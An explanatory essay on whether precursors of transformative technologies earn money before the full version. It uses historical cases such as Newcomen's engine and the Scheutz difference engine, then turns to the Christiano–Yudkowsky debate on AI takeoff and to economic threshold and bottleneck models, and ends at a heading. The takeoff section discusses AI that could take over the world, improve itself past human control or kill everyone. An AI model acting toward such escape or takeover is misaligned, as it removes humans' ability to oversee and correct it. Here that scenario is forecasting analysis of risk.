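# Whether early versions of transformative technologies earn money before the full version exists

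## What the question is and what would count as an answer

A transformative technology is one that changes how a whole society lives and works, as steam power and the computer did. Engineers usually build cruder versions first, sometimes for decades. Customers have bought some of these versions in quantity and ignored others until the technology performed well enough. Early income matters because somebody has to pay for development until the full version exists, and because early sales let everyone else see what is coming.

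Steam power earned money early. Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of British mines in the 1710s. It burned a lot of coal and moved too unevenly to turn machinery, but coal mines had cheap fuel and only needed a pump. Engineers had built about a hundred of these engines by 1733. Textile mills only began to drive their machines with steam in the 1780s.

No company sold a weaker atomic bomb in the 1930s. The United States government paid for the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb, and the first device the project's scientists tested was already close to a usable weapon. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that the first version of a technology is almost always of very little practical use. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus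 for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save its first patient. Korzekwa calls the bomb the clearest exception he knows, and attributes it to haste, secrecy and scarce materials. He thinks that in calmer conditions the scientists would have built a cruder test device first, most likely useless as a weapon. That device would probably have had no buyers either.

### Precursors, full versions and three tests

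The *full version* of a technology is the form that changes the world. For steam, one candidate is the engine that drove factory machinery. A *precursor* is an earlier, weaker or partial form of the same technology, or a component of it sold for another use. Newcomen's pump is a precursor of the factory engine.

"Same technology" has to be defined narrowly. Dynamite sold very well, but it does not count as an early version of the atomic bomb, because it releases chemical energy, and Korzekwa treats the switch from chemical to nuclear reactions as a new method. Without that restriction, one could find a profitable precursor for any technology.

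"Did it earn money?" is really three questions, and it helps to keep them apart:

- The *sale test*: did anyone pay for the precursor?
- The *profit test*: did the sellers cover their costs?
- The *funding test*: did the income pay for the next version?

A technology that fails the funding test can still reach its full version, but it then depends on governments, investors or patrons, who must believe in the full version with little evidence from sales of the early one.

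A Swedish calculating machine shows how widely the answers can differ. In the 1830s Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm publisher, and his son Edvard set out to build a difference engine, a machine that computes mathematical tables by repeated addition. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed one but never finished it. *Georg Scheutz and the First Printing Calculator* (Merzbach, 1977) describes how the Scheutzes' machine was funded and sold. Sweden's parliament voted a grant in 1851, payable only once the machine worked, so private backers carried the risk until then. The Scheutzes finished the engine in 1853, and the Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, bought it for £1,000. The British government ordered another for £1,200 to compute tables of life expectancy.

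The Scheutz engine passes the sale test, since two customers each bought a machine. It fails the profit test because the makers lost money on the British order. They then offered further engines at £2,000 each and found no buyers, and both Scheutzes died bankrupt, according to the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz*. The engine also fails the funding test, because its income financed none of the improved difference engines that other inventors built later. A company with influential Swedish supporters backed Martin Wiberg's machine, and a Boston club and a Philadelphia donor paid for George Grant's.

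Grant could not get gears accurate enough for his calculators, so he cut his own and opened a gear-cutting shop. Merzbach reports that the gear business became extremely successful while the difference engine ended up as a curiosity. So a component can pass the sale and profit tests even when the machine it came from passes neither.

### Value to the seller and value to everyone else

All three tests look at the seller's side. What buyers gain is a separate matter, and what society gains is separate again.

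The buyers of the Scheutz engines probably gained less than they had hoped. Joseph Winlock, who ran the office that prepared the United States Nautical Almanac, had the Albany machine compute tables for Mars. He reported in 1858 that he was not yet convinced it could do any considerable part of the Almanac's work more cheaply than ordinary methods. According to the Computer History Museum, officials in London never got the savings they had hoped for, although Merzbach notes that William Farr, the statistician in charge of the tables, thought the machine had lived up to expectations.

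Across a whole economy the gap runs the other way, and it is enormous. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the benefit of innovation the innovators keep. In his model a new process cuts the cost of a good from C₀ to C₁. The innovator keeps a share α of the saving by charging

P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

and buyers get the rest as a lower price. Rivals then copy the process or invent around it, so after θ years the innovator's share has shrunk to αe^(−λθ), where λ is the yearly rate of erosion. Nordhaus estimates α at about 7 per cent from American data on productivity and profits, and he assumes a λ of 20 per cent a year, in line with data on patent renewals. Suppose, then, that an invention cuts a unit's cost from £10 to £8. The innovator at first makes 14 pence on each unit and the buyer saves £1.86. Ten years later the innovator's cut is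 about 2 pence.

Nordhaus concludes that, from 1948 to 2001, innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations to society. His estimates range from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent.

Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 per cent includes only profit above the normal return on an investment, so it should not be read as a profit margin. A firm that covered its costs and paid its investors an ordinary return would pass the profit test but add nothing to his figure. The figure is also an average. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial fraction of the value of new medicines, whereas farming has had rapid productivity growth without high profits for farmers or equipment makers. Still, the estimate makes it risky to infer from a seller's thin profits that a technology hardly matters.

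### Smooth performance, abrupt value

Progress is *smooth* when it comes in many small steps. A *discontinuity* is a single step that advances some measure by many years of progress at its previous rate. For example, if a measure has been rising by one unit a year and one invention adds thirty units, that invention adds thirty years of progress. Neither definition involves money, which causes a lot of confusion.

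If the maximum length of telegraph cable that engineers could lay grew steadily by a hundred miles a year, a London merchant who wanted prices from New York would still have no use for the cable until it could cross the Atlantic. The merchant would then get the value of the entire line at once. The length of the crossing is a *threshold*, a level of performance below which a given buyer has no use for the product.

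Buyers differ in how well a technology must perform before they will pay for it. Somebody who only wants to cross a narrow sea will pay for a much shorter cable, and will pay years earlier. The same improvement in performance can therefore make income grow gradually or all at once, depending largely on how widely these thresholds differ. If they are scattered, each small improvement brings in a few more customers. If nearly everyone needs the same level of performance, sellers earn almost nothing until they reach it, and then demand rises suddenly.

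Real products usually face several thresholds at once. Korzekwa describes the first cable to reach across the Atlantic, which took an entire day to send a message about as long as a couple of tweets and failed completely after three weeks. The cable was long enough, but speed and reliability were now the obstacles.

A technology can also break the trend before it becomes valuable. Korzekwa reports that the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and then about every six months for more than fifteen years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Yet the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. It was not the laser people wanted, though surgeons were using lasers on eyes within eighteen months.

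### Hindsight and forgotten failures

Two problems affect nearly all the historical evidence. The first is that people identify the full version only after they know what changed the world, and the answer can depend on which form they pick. If the full version of steam power is the factory engine, then mine pumps were precursors that sold for some seventy years. If it is the mine pump, those sales belong to the full version, and the only precursors are the worse pumps of the few years before it.

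Calculating machines raise the same problem. If the full version is the general-purpose automatic computer of the 1940s, then the Scheutz difference engines are precursors that failed commercially and ended in bankruptcy. But the arithmometer, a desk calculator that Charles Xavier Thomas developed in France, is also a precursor, and it became a business. His arithmometers numbered more than 1,200 by 1876. Whether the early versions earned money therefore depends on which line of descent a historian follows. Later success also affects which precursors are remembered. Merzbach observes that interest in Babbage revived in the twentieth century because another of his unfinished designs, the Analytical Engine, so clearly outlined the modern computer. If computers had never been built, fewer people would now know that anyone tried to sell a difference engine.

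The other problem is survivorship bias. Technologies that failed early are often forgotten, so the known cases are mostly successes. In a made-up example, inventors start work on 100 technologies. Twenty find early customers, and ten of those go on to change the world. The other eighty find no early customers, and only two of those change the world. Someone who studied only the twelve successes would see that ten had early customers and conclude that early versions nearly always sell, even though 80 of the 100 technologies had no early customers.

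Most of the failures are missing from this group, and how much that matters depends on the question. The successes are enough to show how often technologies that changed the world had earlier versions that made money, and the answer is ten out of twelve. But predicting whether a technology with early sales will go on to change the world, or whether a new one will find customers at all, requires looking at the failures too.

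Even a list of successful technologies can be skewed. Korzekwa says that his cases mostly began as crowdsourced suggestions of possible discontinuities, and that the selection strongly favoured advances with a clear measure of progress. He estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of the four patterns he describes is mostly wrong.

### The question in AI, and the evidence for it

The question arose for AI from an argument about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from modest to extreme effects on the world. If weaker systems reshape the economy first, governments and the public get some warning and practice, whereas if most of the value comes with the strongest systems, the world might look fairly ordinary until shortly before it changes. Paul Christiano, who expects the gradual version, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the sudden one, argued about it on a Discord server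 in September 2021, as *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* recounts. Christiano predicts, in the wording of *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a gradual takeoff would be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down.

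No single kind of evidence can settle the question. Informal argument is good at finding mechanisms. For example, the claim that a rival will always release a slightly worse product first is a reason to expect early income, but reasoning alone can't show how often that happens or how much money is involved. Economic models make the assumptions explicit, including how similar buyers must be for income to arrive suddenly, but data is needed to show whether real buyers are that similar.

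Surveys of past technologies can show how often something happened, but they tend to count jumps in performance, which may not bring jumps in income. Case histories record prices, orders and buyers, so they are the best place to apply the three tests. But historians pick cases because they are interesting, so a handful of them can't show how often early versions earn money.

Nobody knows yet which unfinished technologies, such as fusion power and quantum computing, will succeed, so hindsight can't distort the decision to include them as cases. But they can't show that income came before the full version, because the full version may never be built.

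AI itself is unfinished in this sense. We can check directly from AI developers' accounts whether today's systems sell, whether they cover their costs and who pays for the next ones. Measuring what customers gain requires separate evidence from experiments, surveys and output figures. None of this evidence can establish how much of AI's eventual value is still to come, which is most of what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

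## The argument over whether a slightly worse version comes first and pays

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case that weaker AI will transform the economy before the strongest AI arrives. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts from the idea that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the whole range of problems people can. The reasoning goes something like this:

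1. A slightly worse version is easier to build, so somebody could build it sooner.
2. Many people are looking for ways to profit from AI, so somebody will build it sooner.
3. The slightly worse version is nearly as valuable as the full version, which here means an AGI powerful enough to take over the world.
4. So the slightly worse version arrives first and changes the world first.

Christiano also thinks that if a company can raise $10 billion to train an AGI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the world. He expects the earlier system's backers to make absurd profits during those six months.

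Christiano tests his whole view with the prediction that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Growth of 10, 15, 25 and 30 per cent in successive years would slightly more than double output, so a one-year doubling after that would prove him right. He would be wrong if a one-year doubling came straight after four years of 5 per cent growth, which would raise output by only about 22 per cent. He expects AI that can produce growth of 50 per cent a year to arrive some years before AI that can produce 100 per cent.

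In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson had similarly argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, so no single project should get far ahead of the rest. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's post as reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. If AGI takes thousands of small improvements, somebody will at some point have a version that lacks only the last few, and rivals will have most of the improvements too. But income needn't grow in small steps just because innovation does, and Yudkowsky concentrated on this point.

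### Does "nearly as valuable" follow from "slightly worse"?

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that something slightly worse nearly always comes first, but he doubts that it is worth much or comes much earlier. In a long online chat with Christiano about the post (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he gave the example of the reactor that physicists built in a Chicago squash court, the first to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A reactor had almost sustained one an hour earlier. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of them was an aeroplane that flew 80 per cent slower.

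In a nuclear reactor, a tiny difference in design can make an enormous difference in output. Yudkowsky compares a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999, where each generation of neutrons is 0.1 per cent smaller than the last, with a factor of 1.001, where each is 0.1 per cent larger. If both reactors start with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 and the second has about 22 billion. He thinks AI that improves AI could behave the same way, producing very little until each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

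Christiano replies that the speed at which AI can improve itself should increase gradually. If some AI could improve itself past human control in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done it in a month, and that slower system would have done it first. He expects the time AI takes to double its output to fall from a year to six months and then three months, rather than jump from never doubling to doubling in days.

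Christiano and Yudkowsky continued a week later with Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the three discussed an artificial bacterium. Yudkowsky thinks that 95 per cent of the technology for a self-replicating organism would not give you even 10 per cent of the impact, presumably because an organism that can't quite copy itself doesn't multiply. He had made a similar point about companies, asking where the earlier firm is that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10 per cent of Amazon.

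Christiano claims that whatever the final system can do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. He told Yudkowsky that he has no strong view about prototypes containing 90 per cent of the technology, so examples of things with 95 per cent of their parts don't quite address his claim. Christiano would not call a bacterium with 95 per cent of its parts slightly worse, because it can't do practically the same thing as a living one.

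That answer makes the claim about value more plausible, but it also requires Christiano to show that such near-equals will exist. The hardest case for him is human evolution. By Yudkowsky's estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery, but they have far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thinks this shows only that AI could go differently. He argues that humans prove a small change to a brain can open up a huge range of new abilities at once, and that a developer looking for useful products might still stumble on such a change.

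A system that performs nearly as well as the full version can still be worth very little to a particular buyer. Yudkowsky's example is a car that "does great at 99% of the road situations", which he calls "economically almost worthless". A taxi company that has to keep a driver in the seat for the other 1 per cent still pays the driver's full wage. Christiano objected that the AI of 2021 was held back much more by being dumb than by failing to cover every case.

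Yudkowsky then described how the 99 per cent car could earn money. Somebody could build a new city where driverless cars would work, with fences around the roads and no other cars. He was complaining that the real world doesn't permit new cities, but the example also shows that the value of an unfinished technology depends on whether buyers can change their surroundings to suit it.

A slightly worse version of a technology is nearly as valuable as the full version only if it does nearly the same job and enough buyers can use it before the full version exists. Yudkowsky agrees that if there are no sudden jumps in the technology, in the thinking ability it produces or in the world where people apply it, somebody should be able to make a lot of money from a more primitive version of any technology that could take over the world.

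### The Wright Flyer and whether investors arrive in time

Christiano's argument also depends on someone spotting the opportunity and paying for it. He and Yudkowsky argued about this using the example of the Wright Flyer. Yudkowsky saw it as an unprecedented prototype, built while most of the money for transport went elsewhere. Christiano answered that engineers had to make the Flyer much better before it mattered, and that aviation became more like an industry as they did. He said this was closely related to why so few people had been working on it. He agreed that the disagreement was roughly "innovation" against "industry".

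Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, tried to restate both positions when Christiano, Ngo and colleagues took up the debate. He described Yudkowsky as thinking that the Wright brothers knew a secret, and Christiano as thinking that nearly everyone knew where the treasure was and also knew that it wouldn't make them rich. Christiano thought the brothers did know a few things, but he still believed that valuable technology usually takes a great deal of work and that bigger rewards usually attract more people to do it.

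People disagree partly because they have different full versions in mind. If the full version is any machine that flies under control, the 1903 Wright Flyer was a sudden success with no useful predecessor. If it is the commercial airliner, the Flyer was a crude precursor, and decades of better aircraft came in between. The Flyer wasn't a valuable product in either case, so it fits poorly with the view that early versions earn good money.

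They had better measurements for the board game Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at the earlier rate but took roughly five. After allowing for extra hardware and for self-play inflating the ratings, Christiano thought DeepMind was probably about ten years ahead of schedule, twice his earlier estimate.

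Christiano still didn't think the jump in Go counted against his view, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies were already spending billions on better software. Whether the field was crowded therefore depends on whether it is defined as software or as Go programs. Investors and forecasters have to choose the definition before a jump, which is harder than choosing it afterward, and Christiano offers no rule for doing so.

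Yudkowsky thinks Christiano is imagining a world without what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, which are important things that people could find out but mostly haven't. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on computing for the real path to AGI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. He contrasts this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when no factories were ready to make mRNA vaccines even though fast vaccines were obviously valuable. This is a good example of investment not happening, but investors didn't necessarily overlook an opportunity. Yudkowsky mentions price ceilings, and a firm that can't charge much in an emergency has little reason to keep an idle factory ready for one.

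The strongest case for the gradual view is the growth Christiano expected in AI research spending. In 2021 he put it at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something like trillions before AGI. That much money would pay for many more researchers, making them less likely to overlook a large shortcut. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from a total of $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

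But heavy investment can also weaken the argument. Christiano expected large revenues, but he also expected much of the money to be invested in the hope of future profit. Investors willing to wait can pay for the full version even if the precursor doesn't sell. The precursor then exists, as Christiano says it will, but its developers may never turn it into a product.

### Permission to sell

Yudkowsky has a separate reason to doubt that even capable early AI will earn much. He thinks regulators and institutions block most small improvements. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, but a company then needed years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. He makes the same argument about houses, which are often illegal to build however cheaply a robot could build them. He thinks only an AI powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy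 altogether would produce the large gains.

Cotra replied that huge gains could come from lightly regulated industries that don't deal with the public, such as software and hardware research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Google was already using machine learning to share work among its AI chips. Yudkowsky thought this use would soon run out of things to improve, and that Codex, OpenAI's newly released code-writing AI, could matter far more. Christiano added that nobody expects housing and healthcare to play a large part early in explosive growth. He would look at factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment.

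Cotra's reply seems right about sales. A precursor needs only one willing customer in one permissive industry to pass the sale test. World output is much harder to raise because it includes industries such as housing and health care, where approval is slow. Yudkowsky imagines a company whose technology could drive a car safely but would end the world a few years before the car was approved.

Christiano expected Codex's income to rise quickly to under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. AI developers now take in tens of billions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the economy rejects all modest improvements. But in the same conversation, Yudkowsky included a "super Codex" and a hundred-billion-dollar business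 in AI companions among the things he thought people might see within ten years without AGI. So large revenue from weak AI doesn't refute him, though it makes regulation look like a weaker barrier than he suggested.

He also warned that income could understate how much AI was contributing. If several companies sell similar coding tools, competition may keep their earnings far below the value the tools produce, however good the tools get.

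### Physics and base rates

Christiano bases much of his confidence on history. He thinks AI will develop like computers, cars, trains and solar panels, with nuclear weapons as the most extreme plausible comparison. He thinks even the bomb was less sudden than people assume, because the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending. In his view, the first bombs did not yet greatly improve destruction per dollar, and a large improvement would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more.

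Bensinger objects to using the history of other technologies to predict the impact of the first AGI. He imagines an alien telling somebody in 1800 that new physics would one day allow bombs that could level a city. To estimate how destructive the first one would be, that person should try to work out the physics, and should spend almost no time on how little the first steam engine or telescope had changed. In the same way, Bensinger thinks the effect of the first AGI depends on how general intelligence works, and that humans already show it can take over a planet. Given this more specific evidence, he thinks the record of other technologies matters little.

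Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, defended starting from base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. If one technology in twenty has had an immediate large impact, Shah would give the next one about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same, then adjust as he learned how it worked. He compared this to hearing that a stranger has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. You should think it unlikely, since most people don't have one, but change your mind if you find out that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

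Shah agrees with Bensinger that "totally new physics" would be a good reason to move away from the base rate, but he doesn't see anything like it in AI. He thinks the point where AI reaches human level looks a bit like the first bridge longer than ten metres, which nobody had reason to treat as special. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought that history could help in other ways too, for example by showing how rare great leaps of insight are and how people tend to exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies. Bensinger answered that you can't predict the size of a nuclear explosion from either fact.

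*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, is closer to Shah's view. The group found none of the arguments it had seen convincing enough to put the chance of a large jump in AI above the very low base rate for all technologies, though it considers the question open. I think Shah's starting point is reasonable for somebody who knows little about the mechanism, and Bensinger hasn't shown that he knows enough to discard it. But even a perfect count of past jumps in performance wouldn't prove the claim about value.

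### World output as a measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks people rely too much on world output when they talk about takeoff. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change how things turn out, matters more. AI could bring the world to that point before it adds much to output, in which case the economic figures would look normal until it was too late to act on them.

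Another problem arises even for someone who only cares about the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because it might have little effect on the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 0.3 per cent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. World output then grows by about 6 per cent in the first year, 28 per cent in the second and 200 per cent in the third. It doubles within one year without first doubling over four, even though AI grew at a constant rate. If AI only tripled each year, the same economy would pass the test.

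The test therefore measures how fast AI's share grows as well as how smoothly, which matters for forecasts such as Tom Davidson's. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, in his model AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The change is continuous but takes less than the four years Christiano's test requires, so output might not double in time unless AI had already raised growth a good deal before reaching 20 per cent.

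In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen calls the doubling test arbitrary and would rather discuss particular milestones. He also worries that people attach other beliefs to "slow takeoff", such as that the public will have woken up by then or that AI will be easier to make safe. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so his forecast is less one-sided than the debate can make it sound.

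*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, rejects much of what both men expect. It argues that no level of capability has special significance, that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. This fits Christiano's doubts about sudden thresholds, but not his expectation that slightly weaker AI would produce absurd profits and explosive growth.

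Yudkowsky doesn't think early income would make anyone safer. He allows that somebody might sell a superhuman translator for six months and make a lot of money before a more powerful AI killed everyone. This makes it hard for him and Christiano to bet, since nobody would be alive to collect in the outcome he most expects. They came close to agreeing that a year of 10 per cent growth in world output would favour Christiano's view, if the growth clearly came from AI and not from a rebound after a recession. World output was growing by 3 to 4 per cent a year when they discussed it, and growth has not come near 10 per cent in any year since.

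## Economic models of how value rises with capability

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, but they disagreed about how much that version would be worth. Economists have models for working this out from a few facts about the buyers and their work. In all the examples below, capability improves steadily, but value sometimes rises with it and sometimes hardly changes for years before rising sharply.

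### Buyers with different thresholds

The simplest model needs only a list of buyers and the minimum performance each will accept. *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (Adner and Levinthal, 2001) adds a price limit for each buyer, the most they would pay for a product that just meets that minimum. A low price can't make up for performance below the minimum. For example, a machinist who drills high-precision parts can't use an imprecise drill press, however cheap it is.

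Suppose there are N buyers, each of whom pays a price p every year once the product is good enough. If F(x) is the share of buyers whose threshold is at or below the current performance x, yearly revenue is

R = p × N × F(x)

An invented example shows how much the spread of firms' performance thresholds matters. A machine's performance rises by 10 points a year, and 100 firms will each pay £1,000 a year for the machine once it reaches the performance they need. In the spread-out market, one firm needs a performance of 1, another needs 2, and so on up to 100. In the clustered market, five firms need 30, ninety need 85 and five need 100.

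| Year | Performance | Revenue, spread-out market | Revenue, clustered market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | £10,000 | £0 |
| 3 | 30 | £30,000 | £5,000 |
| 5 | 50 | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| 8 | 80 | £80,000 | £5,000 |
| 9 | 90 | £90,000 | £95,000 |
| 10 | 100 | £100,000 | £100,000 |

The engineers make the same progress in both markets, and the two markets end up with the same revenue. But over the first eight years, the spread-out market brings in £360,000 and the clustered one £30,000.

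Adner and Levinthal studied only the case where consumers' thresholds are spread out. In their simulation, two firms compete for 100 consumers whose minimum performance thresholds fall evenly between 1 and 20. A crude new product starts with a performance of 2, so only a few consumers can use it. In each period a firm can add a point of performance, which makes the product slightly more expensive to produce, or cut its production cost by 5 per cent, or do some of both. In a typical run, the firms first improved performance even though the price went up. From about period 12 they mostly cut costs, and after period 33 performance kept rising while the price stayed roughly level. Repeating the simulation with 50 randomly drawn populations produced the same pattern.

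The firms in this simulation pick whatever will earn the most in the next period. When thresholds are spread out, they have reason to keep improving, because nearly every improvement wins a customer. In the clustered market from the table, a firm with a performance of 40 would gain no customers by reaching 50, so it would have little reason to improve. The simulation therefore can't show that a market will finance a technology across a wide gap between thresholds.

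A few early buyers can still provide substantial revenue if they will pay enough. If the five early firms in the clustered market each paid £6,000 a year, they would bring in £30,000, as much as the spread-out market does in year 3. Adner and Levinthal give the example of xerography, the copying process behind Xerox machines. Its first customers were firms that made master plates for offset printing. They could use the machine for one specialised job, while other potential customers found it too complicated and unreliable. Offices needed a much better machine and bought it later.

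Revenue can also stop rising when performance is already high. Personal computers became more than four times as powerful between 1992 and 1996, but their average price stayed at around $2,000. Most buyers already had what they needed, so they took the better machine but wouldn't pay more for it.

Thresholds can also move. Adner and Levinthal note that new software keeps raising the performance people need from a computer, but that in 1997 the internet created a use for cheaper, less powerful ones. An investor who asks customers what they need today may therefore get an answer that is outdated by the time the product is ready.

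### Jobs in which every step has to work

A single buyer can have a sharp threshold if the job has many steps and one mistake ruins it. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models this kind of production. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In the simplest version, a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability q, and mistakes in different steps are independent, so the whole job succeeds with probability qⁿ. A machine that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step job only about 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds about 36 per cent of the time, at 99 per cent about 82 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent about 98 per cent.

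A person who checks the machine's work changes this a great deal. Suppose a finished job sells for £100 and a flawed one is worthless. A worker who does all 20 steps by hand costs £4 a step and makes no mistakes, which leaves £20 of the price. The machine costs almost nothing to run. A firm can let it work alone, or it can pay someone £1 to check each step and another £4 to redo each step that failed. The cost of the checked job is then

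20 × [1 + 4(1 − q)] = 100 − 80q

and the firm keeps £80 × q.

| Success per step | Whole job succeeds unaided | Firm keeps, machine alone | Firm keeps, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost never | £0 | £40 |
| 90% | 12% | £12 | £72 |
| 95% | 36% | £36 | £76 |
| 99% | 82% | £82 | £79 |
| 99.9% | 98% | £98 | £80 |

Without a checker, the machine beats the hand worker only when it gets more than about 92 per cent of steps right. With a checker, it is worth using above 25 per cent, and each further percentage point saves the firm another 80 pence. The firm should keep the checker until the machine reaches about 98.8 per cent. By then, the firm has gradually received roughly three quarters of the total gain.

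This depends on checking being cheap. If a step costs c to check and d to do by hand, a checked machine saves money only when c is less than q × d. When checking costs as much as doing the work, using a checked machine that ever makes mistakes costs more than doing the work by hand. Yudkowsky's 99 per cent car has this problem because its checker is a full-time driver. The checker in the example also catches every mistake before it affects the next step, which real checkers won't always do.

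The length of the job matters too. At 95 per cent reliability per step, a machine working alone completes a 5-step job 77 per cent of the time and a 100-step job less than 1 per cent of the time. Customers with short jobs can therefore buy years before customers with long ones. In a market with jobs of many lengths, customers will start buying at different levels of reliability, even if no one checks the machine's work.

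The speed at which error rates fall also matters. If engineers halve the error rate per step every year, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 per cent, a 20-step job succeeds 12, 36, 60 and then 78 per cent of the time. That is fast, but gradual enough for a customer to anticipate. An overnight jump would need either a sudden fall in errors or a much longer job.

Kremer was mainly interested in workers, and showed that those who make few mistakes end up working together and that wages rise steeply with skill. The same arithmetic affects who will pay for a better machine. A £100 product might take 20 steps, with a machine doing one and people doing the other 19. Improving the machine from 90 to 99 per cent reliability is worth about £7.40 per product if the people get each step right 99 per cent of the time, but only about £1.20 if they manage 90 per cent. So careful firms should pay the most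 for a very reliable machine. They also lose the most from an unreliable one, which makes them poor customers for a crude early version.

### Tasks that hold back everything else

A machine can do its part of the work perfectly and still add little if another part, the weak link, can't keep up. If a restaurant gets a robot that cooks unlimited meals but still has only two waiters, it can serve only as many meals as they can carry.

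*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the whole economy. It builds on an earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which bottlenecks can limit growth but growth can still explode if AI does all the work of producing both goods and ideas. Both models depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily extra output from one task can make up for a shortage in another. When σ = 0, extra output doesn't help at all, as in the restaurant. Whenever σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited.

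To see how much partial automation is worth, start with an economy in which people do everything. All tasks matter equally, and workers divide their time evenly among them. Choose units so that each task has an output of 1. Total output is

Y = [average of Yᵢ^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ), where ρ = (1 − σ)/σ

and Yᵢ is the output of task i. Since every Yᵢ is 1, Y is also 1. Machines then take over a share β of the tasks and produce without limit.

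1. For the automated tasks, Yᵢ is infinite. Because ρ is positive, Yᵢ^(−ρ) is zero, so these tasks no longer hold anything back.
2. Their workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks, whose share is 1 − β. Each of those tasks now has an output of 1/(1 − β).
3. The average is therefore (1 − β) × (1 − β)^ρ, or (1 − β)^(1+ρ).
4. Raising this to the power −1/ρ gives

Y = (1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level for σ close to 0 and for σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

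| Share of tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 |

When σ is near 0, automating half of all tasks doubles output. Doubling output would be an enormous change, but it is only about 1 per cent of the gain from automating 99 per cent of tasks. Automating 90 per cent gives about 9 per cent of that gain.

Sellers could therefore earn enough from the early versions that an investor might think AI was already a mature business, yet still be earning a small fraction of what later versions would bring. Suppose the economy starts with an output of £1 trillion a year and the sellers keep 2 per cent of the output they add, close to the share that Nordhaus estimated innovators keep as extra profit. They would earn £20 billion a year with half the tasks automated, £180 billion with 90 per cent, and almost £2 trillion with 99 per cent.

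In this model, doing more kinds of task raises output far more than doing the same tasks better. If machines made half the tasks 10 times as productive and σ were near 0, output would rise to about 1.8 times its old level. Making those tasks 10,000 times as productive would raise it only to about twice its old level. This further thousandfold improvement in capability would add about 10 per cent to output, which could easily be missed in output data alone.

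Weak links don't have to produce a sudden rise, though. Output in the formula depends on the share of tasks that people still do, and if σ is near 0, output doubles each time that share halves. If the share shrinks at a constant rate, output grows at a constant rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share has been shrinking by about 1.7 per cent a year in American private business since 1950. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives growth of about 2.4 per cent a year, a fairly ordinary rate. Growth speeds up only if automation shrinks the remaining share at a faster rate.

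#### How much depends on workers moving

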